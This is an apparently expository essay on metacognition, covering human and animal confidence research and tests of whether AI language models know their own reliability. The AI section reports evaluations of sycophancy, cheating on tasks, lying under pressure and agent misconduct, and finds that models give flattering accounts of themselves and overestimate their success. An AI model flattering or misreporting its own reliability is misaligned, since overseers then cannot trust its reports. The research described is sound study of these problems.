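In practice she would have to go by a feeling of uncertainty. Suppose a wrong answer costs two points and she passes whenever she feels unsure. If she feels unsure about 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, she averages 0.23 points per question. If she feels unsure about half of each, she averages only 0.05, which is less than she would get by answering every question. Passing when unsure improves her score only if she feels unsure about hard questions more than 1.4 times as often as about easy ones.

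### Measuring performance and self-monitoring separately

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It differs from calibration. Suppose the contestant feels 60% sure of her answers to easy questions and 20% sure on hard ones. She can tell the two kinds of question apart perfectly, but she is badly underconfident about both. If she answered only when she felt more than two-thirds sure, she would pass on every question and score nothing.

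Correlating people's confidence with their accuracy is one way to measure metacognitive sensitivity, but the correlation also depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, right answers tend to rest on much stronger evidence than wrong ones, so people can tell them apart more easily.

Psychologists therefore start by measuring performance with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose someone has to say whether a diamond appeared on the left or the right. They answer "left" on 75% of the trials where it was on the left and on 25% of those where it was on the right. Then:

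d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) ≈ 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.35

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the person distinguishes the two positions better, whichever answer they tend to favour.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau then introduced meta-d′, the d′ one would infer from a person's confidence ratings by assuming the ratings made full use of the evidence behind the answers. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the person's confidence is as informative as one would expect from how well they do the task. If the ratio is close to 0, their confidence is almost no guide to whether they are right. Researchers also apply such measures to AI models.

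*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this ratio and 16 other measures on existing data. Lowering the confidence ratings for a few right answers and raising them for a few wrong ones reduced all 17 scores, as it should. The simpler measures rose sharply when the stimuli became easier to tell apart, while the ratio fell only slightly. But when 70 people did the same task on six days, the agreement between their ratios on different days was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. Perfect agreement would be 1, and the agreement for their average confidence was over 0.86. The ratio therefore seems better suited to comparing groups or conditions than to ranking individuals.

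### Good performance with poor self-knowledge

People with blindsight can locate things they say they cannot see. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* describes how Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed using bets to test whether such people know when they are right. If they do, they should bet more on their right answers. A patient known as GY bet high after only 48% of his correct answers about things in his blind field.

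This doesn't prove that GY was unaware of being right. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* points out that people who especially dislike losing may bet low even when they are fairly sure, and that changing the size of the bets changes how often people bet high. But GY's confidence ratings also suggest that he was unaware. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reports that he sometimes felt highly confident, but that his confidence was generally a poor guide to his accuracy, giving him a fairly good d′ but a very low meta-d′. The same paper reproduced this pattern in an artificial neural network by reducing activity in its first layer to 1% of the normal level. The network still did well at its visual task, but its confidence ratings no longer predicted its accuracy.

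*The nature of blindsight* reports evidence against some researchers' view that blindsight is just weak conscious vision. When experimenters match a patient's accuracy in the blind and sighted fields, the patient still reports seeing things only in the sighted one. The paper also describes an experiment in which the patient GY had to give the opposite of what he was shown, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He could do the ordinary version of the task but did no better than chance at this one, so he apparently had the information but could not apply a new rule to it.

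Conversely, people who are only guessing can still be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) asked 450 people to judge whether items followed a set of rules and to rate their confidence. They used some of each person's answers to identify those who were guessing, then found this pattern in the same people's remaining answers, which were also no better than chance. In standard signal detection theory, meta-d′ can't be higher than d′, so these people's confidence must have drawn on something that their answers did not.

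Brain damage can also affect self-monitoring while leaving performance intact. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex, patients with damage to the temporal lobe, and healthy people. Everyone did 200 trials of each of two tasks and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer. In one task, they saw two circles for 0.7 seconds and said which contained more dots. A computer adjusted the difference in the number of dots to keep everyone's accuracy similar. In the other task, they studied lists of 50 words and then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs.

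| Group | Correct answers about dots | Average confidence about dots | meta-d′/d′ for dots | meta-d′/d′ for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 patients with anterior prefrontal damage | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| 11 patients with temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 19 healthy people | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage judged the dots as well as the others and were about as confident overall, but their confidence was a much worse guide to which of their answers were right. On the memory task, it was as good a guide as anyone else's. So a person can monitor one faculty well and another badly. There were only seven patients, and their damage often extended beyond the area of interest, so the experiment is better evidence of this separation than of which part of the brain is responsible.

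### Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

Magnetic pulses can temporarily reduce activity in part of a healthy person's brain. Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues (2010), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness*, used them on both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. Afterwards people were still as good at identifying shapes, but they rated the shapes they identified correctly as less visible. Their meta-d′ fell by about 0.4 relative to d′, compared with sham stimulation.

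Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate this with 90 volunteers. A square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds, and the volunteers said which was on which side and whether they had any confidence in their answer. They did 300 trials before the stimulation and 300 after. A control group received real pulses at the top of the head. Bor and colleagues found no sign that prefrontal stimulation impaired metacognition, here the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. In a second experiment with 17 usable participants, three became much worse at this after prefrontal stimulation, four became much better, and ten changed little. All three who became worse also changed considerably after the control stimulation.

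The two teams disagreed about which participants to include. The function z goes to infinity as a proportion approaches 0 or 1, so when people almost always give the same response, a few trials can greatly change their meta-d′. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a relevant response rate below 5% or above 95%. This rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the original experiment. When Bor and colleagues put the excluded people back into their first experiment, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the control group on one measure, but mostly because the control group had improved.

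Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 with simulations in which including such people did not produce more false positives, and argued that excluding them had made a real effect harder to detect. The replication team, Bor, Barrett and colleagues, answered in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018) that a score that no longer measures metacognition should be excluded whatever its effect on the statistics. They also reported that the difference disappeared when they calculated meta-d′ in either of two other ways, even with everyone included. This is a good reason to doubt that they had accidentally replicated the original result.

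Later experiments have not settled the matter. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, used brain scans to aim the pulses more precisely. Stimulation made people worse at telling when they were right about whether a face was upside down, but not about whether it was happy or fearful. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, found no effect with the original shapes but found one with shapes whose outlines were illusory. They analysed data from 21 people. Their preregistered plan, *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, had called for 62, but the pandemic and a lack of funds kept them from recruiting that many.

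There is better evidence that stimulation can change how confident people are overall. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (Mattes and Soutschek, 2025), a weak electric current lowered people's confidence without affecting their accuracy. *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, an experiment with 88 people, found that magnetic stimulation further back in the brain weakened the influence of expectations on confidence but did not change metacognitive sensitivity. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, still presents magnetic stimulation as causal evidence that the prefrontal cortex is needed for accurate self-monitoring, which seems too strong given the failed replication and the small samples.

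### Confidence and the search for information

People can also use a feeling of uncertainty to decide when to look again. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people judged the colour of a display and could sometimes choose to see it again. They chose to look again more often in conditions where they tended to be less confident, even after allowing for their accuracy and speed. Accuracy and speed no longer predicted their choices after allowing for confidence.

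*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, reports that this tendency is stronger in people with better metacognition. But people also rely on their confidence when it is a poor indicator of accuracy. In one experiment the review describes, French participants judged whether news headlines were true and could then pay a small fee to find out. They were more willing to pay when they felt less sure, although their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Some therefore paid to check headlines they had judged correctly and did not check ones they had misjudged.

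A little knowledge can also make people stop looking for information too soon. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a 2026 experiment on medical diagnosis, compared people who had received no information about a disease, brief information, or more. Those with brief information were the least likely to ask for further information. Their rate was 15 percentage points lower than that of people with none and 22 points lower than that of people with more. The paper's title links this to overconfidence.

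### Animals that decline difficult trials

Animals can't say how confident they are, but experimenters can let them skip trials. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* summarises experiments in which monkeys learned to sort stimuli, for example into bright and dim. They made the most mistakes with stimuli near the boundary between categories. When experimenters added a third response that skipped the trial, the monkeys used it on just those stimuli.

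This could be simple conditioning. Stimuli near the boundary had more often led to penalties, so the monkeys may have learned to skip them, just as they learned to give one response to bright stimuli and another to dim ones. They would then have learned something about the stimuli but nothing about themselves. In the quiz, a contestant who had memorised which topics to avoid would score as well as one who could feel her own uncertainty, but only until the topics changed.

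Tests of memory are harder to explain by conditioning, because what the animal sees doesn't show whether it remembers. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes one by Robert Hampton, in which monkeys had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. On some trials they could decline the test and get a less attractive food reward instead. After longer delays they remembered less and declined more tests, but they still did well on the tests they chose to take. If they had responded only to the length of the delay, they would still have declined more tests after long delays, but they would have done no better on the ones they accepted than on the ones they couldn't refuse.

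The same work describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys bet on their own answers. The monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine pictures. After choosing, they touched one of two icons. One gave a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. They chose the riskier icon more often when they were right.

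Other experimenters have tested whether animals carry the skipping response over to new tasks, or have delayed all rewards and penalties until the end of a series of trials so that the animal can't easily connect them with particular stimuli. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, reports a consensus that simple conditioning can't explain all the results, but also says that no single kind of experiment rules out every alternative explanation. For example, an animal might respond to its own hesitation, which would be a cue about itself but a much simpler one than a belief about its memory.

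Work on brain damage adds some support. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) found that monkeys need the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but not the orbitofrontal cortex, to judge their own memories. If the monkeys had only learned which stimuli to avoid, it would be less clear why these judgments depend on this particular area.

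### When two people share their confidence

Self-monitoring can also help other people decide whom to believe. Bahrami and colleagues studied pairs of people who saw the same brief display, made separate judgments, and then agreed on a joint answer. In their model, each person shares how confident they are, and the pair gives both people's confidence equal weight. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to differences in the display, the pair's sensitivity is:

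s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally good observers do about 41% better together than either does alone, because their errors partly cancel out. If one is much worse, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker observer's less informative confidence gets as much weight as the stronger one's. A pair that knew how good each member was could weight their evidence accordingly and reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities. This is never lower than the better member's sensitivity.

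| Weaker member's sensitivity as a share of the stronger's | Pair's sensitivity relative to its better member, with equal weight | With weights based on each member's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 1.02 |

In the model, sharing confidence helps only if the weaker member is at least about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami and colleagues found that real pairs benefited most from talking when this figure was above about 60%. When the experimenters made one person's display noisier than the other's, pairs did better if they shared their confidence without words, possibly because people give their own opinions too much weight when they talk.

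Two people's confidence can help show which of them is better. *Does interaction matter* tested a rule that takes the more confident person's answer. Rescaling the ratings so that both people used the scale in the same way slightly helped similar pairs but harmed dissimilar ones. A 2026 study, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to move closer together over time. In an unequal pair, this could hide the difference in ability.

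*The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* kept participants' performance on the basic task constant and found that pairs gained more from working together when their members were better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

### Learning one's overall accuracy

An unequal pair needs to know how accurate each member usually is. People can sometimes learn this from feedback, and weather forecasters are the standard example. American forecasters have long given numerical probabilities of rain, and they soon find out whether it rained. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that these forecasters were very well calibrated. Computer forecasts and long weather records may also have helped them.

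Tournament chess players also get frequent and accurate feedback, yet on average they remain overconfident. This may be partly because a chess player can assume that a disappointing rating lags behind their real strength, whereas a forecaster gives a number for a particular event and can compare it directly with the outcome.

Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in 1999 that people who are bad at something overrate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own mistakes. In their experiments, the worst performers overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers tended to underestimate themselves. This became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

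But this pattern can arise even if everyone has equally poor insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are better than 60% of people. Those in the bottom quarter are on average better than only about 12%, so they overestimate themselves by about 48 percentage points. Those in the top quarter are on average better than about 88%, so they underestimate themselves by about 28 points. Luck on the test exaggerates the pattern, because some people in the bottom quarter are better than their scores suggest. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also account for the limits of the scale, since someone with the lowest possible score can't underestimate it.

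*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* notes that some of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments, and several later ones, count against explaining the effect by luck alone. *Skill and self-knowledge* tested more directly whether differences in metacognition cause it. It measured people's skill and the errors in their self-estimates on separate sets of trials, so that luck on one set would not affect both. Less skilled people still overrated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error when they compared themselves with others. But differences in metacognition contributed almost nothing to this, or slightly reduced it.

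*Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* (2026) distinguishes people's confidence in particular answers from their beliefs about their general ability, and notes that one can be accurate while the other is badly distorted. Someone who greatly overrates their ability could still do well in a quiz that let them drop their ten least certain answers, as long as they were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

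## How far AI language models know their own reliability

Researchers can study language models in ways they can't study people. They can ask a model the same question again without it remembering the first time, compare it with other models trained on much the same text, and change the activity inside its network while it answers.

Researchers test whether a language model can give calibrated confidence in its answers, predict its own success or behaviour beforehand, and detect its own internal states. A model can do the first two well without knowing anything about itself in particular. The same questions are hard for most models, so a model that has learned what is hard for AI in general can predict many of its own mistakes. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which means information about a model that is available to the model itself but not to an equally well-informed outsider.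 As a control, they usually have another model make the same predictions.

### Confidence in an answer

Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that language models can predict which factual questions they will answer correctly. This left open how much the predictions depend on what the particular model knows. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a direct test in which a Qwen model and a Llama model each predicted which questions it would answer correctly and which the other would. Each predicted the other's results about as well as its own.

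In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's mistakes from the activity inside its own network or inside another model's. Their models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's mistakes will mostly predict the other's. This overlap can hide a real advantage of using a model's own activity, so they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, the model's own activity predicted its mistakes better, by about 5%, but in mathematics it did no better. This makes sense if recalling a fact depends on what a model happened to store, while a calculation is about equally hard for every model.

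Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, ran a similar test on versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured one answer over the alternatives. When one version was right and another was wrong, the right one was more confident in about 63% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, after an adjustment for later versions usually being better. Even a method trained on the versions in the test reached only 67% to 75%. So confidence follows changes in what a model knows, but only loosely.

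For many purposes, a model doesn't need privileged access to its own reliability. A quiz contestant who passes on hard questions gains just as much if everyone else finds them hard too. Privileged access matters when someone has to choose between two models, or when a model has learned something that changes which questions it finds hard.

### Predicting success before trying

Models usually overestimate how well they will do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025). All were overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

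*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same problem on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

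*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models for privileged access to their own abilities. Moran and Whiting asked each model whether it could answer a question, then looked at cases where one model said yes and another said no. If the models knew their own abilities, the one that said yes should have tended to do better. After accounting for some models being better overall, Moran and Whiting found almost no sign of this tendency. It appeared in mathematics only because some models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

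That is a sensible way to find out, but it isn't a prediction made beforehand. The models' written reasoning also contained information that their answers left out. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of this text predicted success better than the model's own yes or no.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same information could predict it. The advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks.

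Gondil (2026) studied a more important behaviour in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asking four models whether they would refuse various requests, some of them harmful, and then making the same requests in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, but only about 78% of the time on requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Gondil did not test, for comparison, how well one model could predict another's refusals. An outsider might have done nearly as well, because most models refuse clearly harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

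Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test with such controls. Their nine evaluations covered capability, demographic bias, sycophancy, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), drawn from six companies and laboratories. They ran each frontier model with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

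To test sycophancy, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then had the model predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly across subjects and 0 would mean no relation.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
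|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | A different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
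| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average | +0.53 |

When a model was given only a description, not the exact questions, its account of itself was almost useless for predicting its behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the model did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about itself. (The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance.) Each model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27.

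Models had little individual capability to know about, since only about 4% of the measurable variation in capability was specific to a model. On some of the tests of agents, the figure was about 97%, but in those tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction and may have been unable to foresee the rest. The one faint sign of self-knowledge was that, with the exact questions, models' answers added a little to what one could predict from other models' behaviour, although a generally better reading of the questions could also explain this.

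Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller models. Their self-report correlations were 0.02 higher on the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that kind of behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly reflected how it behaved before.

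### Detecting an injected concept

The best evidence that models can detect their own states comes from altering those states. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used them to inject concepts into several versions of Anthropic's model Claude:

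1. Record the activations when the model is asked about a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern representing bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it notices one.
4. Add the pattern to its activations while it answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and correctly identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when concepts were injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it reported no injected thoughts. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added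 that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model about its own reply instead of about injected thoughts. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text of the conversation.

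*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how smaller models that anyone can download detect injected thoughts. Soon after the injection, certain patterns of activity respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later activity that would otherwise lead the model to deny noticing an injected thought. The ability appears during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Before its later training, Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one.

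| Model | Detects an injection | Detects it and names the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before later training | About 40% | – | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after later training | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same model with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The last row suggests that training a model to refuse some requests also makes it deny having internal states it can detect. A small trained adjustment to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without a meaningful rise in false positives. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly reports that information about the injection is present in the middle layers but weakens before the model answers. The results also depend on the wording. Telling one Llama model more about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but doing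 the same with a Qwen model raised its accuracy.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a control without an injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. The models that could detect injections often reported one here too. Even when they had the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

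These models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection isn't enough to show that a model can introspect. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high would also detect injections, but few people would say it was reflecting on its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they did not test Claude.

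### Why these findings are compatible

Lindsey's positive results concern concepts injected into the network. An injected concept is present while the model answers, so the answer can depend on it directly. Blandfort and Pawar's negative results concern tendencies, such as giving in to users when they object, that are patterns across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents such a pattern. Similarly, people can notice a sudden pain without knowing how often they interrupt others.

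This also fits with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested how well models' explanations of particular answers help predict their behaviour. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This was true even for models that don't reason in writing first. A model explaining one answer can draw on whatever produced that answer, but it has much less to draw on when predicting its behaviour in general.

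The injection experiments also show only an occasional ability to notice injected concepts under favourable conditions. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Someone could have this ability and still be a poor judge of their own character.

Neither kind of experiment shows that a model can detect its own bad reasoning. Noticing an injected thought about bread, for example, is different from noticing a mistake. If unusual internal states tended to accompany mistakes, a model that noticed those states would have something like the pilot's oxygen alarm, but whether they do would need a separate test.

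### Choosing which tasks to attempt

To find out whether self-knowledge improves decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model earned $1 for each accepted task it solved and lost $1 for each it failed. It had a 50% chance of solving any given task, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

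Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon became more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and continued to earn about nothing. All the models made fairly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

The successful models had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, and earned more mainly because they accepted fewer. A model that declined tasks at random would still earn nothing, but even a weak ability to tell tasks apart becomes more valuable when a model uses it to reject more of them. Suppose a model has a 64% chance of giving a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it can solve than to one it can't. If its estimates follow ordinary bell curves, it earns about 2 cents per contract by accepting the most promising 95%, and about 10 cents by accepting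 the most promising half. With perfect knowledge, it would earn 50 cents. So learning that it fails half the time can help a model a lot, but only if it also has some ability to tell which tasks it will fail.

Gondil's refusal experiment shows how useful a model's confidence ratings can be when they track its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. This implies that about 80% of the rest were correct, so it would make sense to send those to a person. The same policy would work badly for Llama 3.1 405B, which was right 76.3% of the time when most confident but about 94% of the time otherwise.

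### Knowing when to stop and checking finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether models could predict failure on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model did each task, and another estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The researchers told a further copy to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a solved task got a higher estimate than a failed one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

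| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work | Ranking after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the finished work than after. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the work helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task was.

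If Claude's figure of 64% before the work is accurate, letting it attempt only the more promising half of the tasks could be expected to raise its success rate from 27% to about 35%. With so few tasks, though, the true figure could be as low as 49%, in which case selecting tasks this way would not help.

Stopping partway would have worked even less well. Claude's confidence fell as it worked on 97% of tasks, but the drop was slightly larger on those it solved. Using the drop as a signal to stop would have abandoned slightly more good attempts than failed ones. Gemini did improve, from 49% a quarter of the way through to 64% at the halfway point.

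Barkan and colleagues had models report their confidence after every step of programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Claude Opus 4.5 did in the other experiment. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and in this one the model doing the work made the estimates. In four of the ten models, final estimates separated success from failure significantly better than those after the first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

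Such estimates can seem more useful than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score combining estimates from many steps and tasks reflects differences in task difficulty and in how far along the model is, as well as real foresight. A model could score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it couldn't tell which of its attempts at them were going wrong.

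To correct a mistake without outside feedback, a model first has to find it, and being told to look for bugs sometimes helped. In one case, a model gave an incorrect one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. When told to find problems, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information, and lowered its estimate to 25%. Across all three models, looking for bugs reduced confident predictions of success from 72% of failed tasks to 45%.

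Much of this, however, was a general drop in confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 12 points for failed work and 11 for successful work, so it was no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction based on past results calibrated its estimates much better than searching for bugs did. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for failed work, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment measured only the estimates, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the models could have fixed.

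Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own work better. But the reliability of some AI work doesn't depend on the model's judgment of it. AI proofs of major theorems in 2026 came with versions checked in the proof checker Lean. One was OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).
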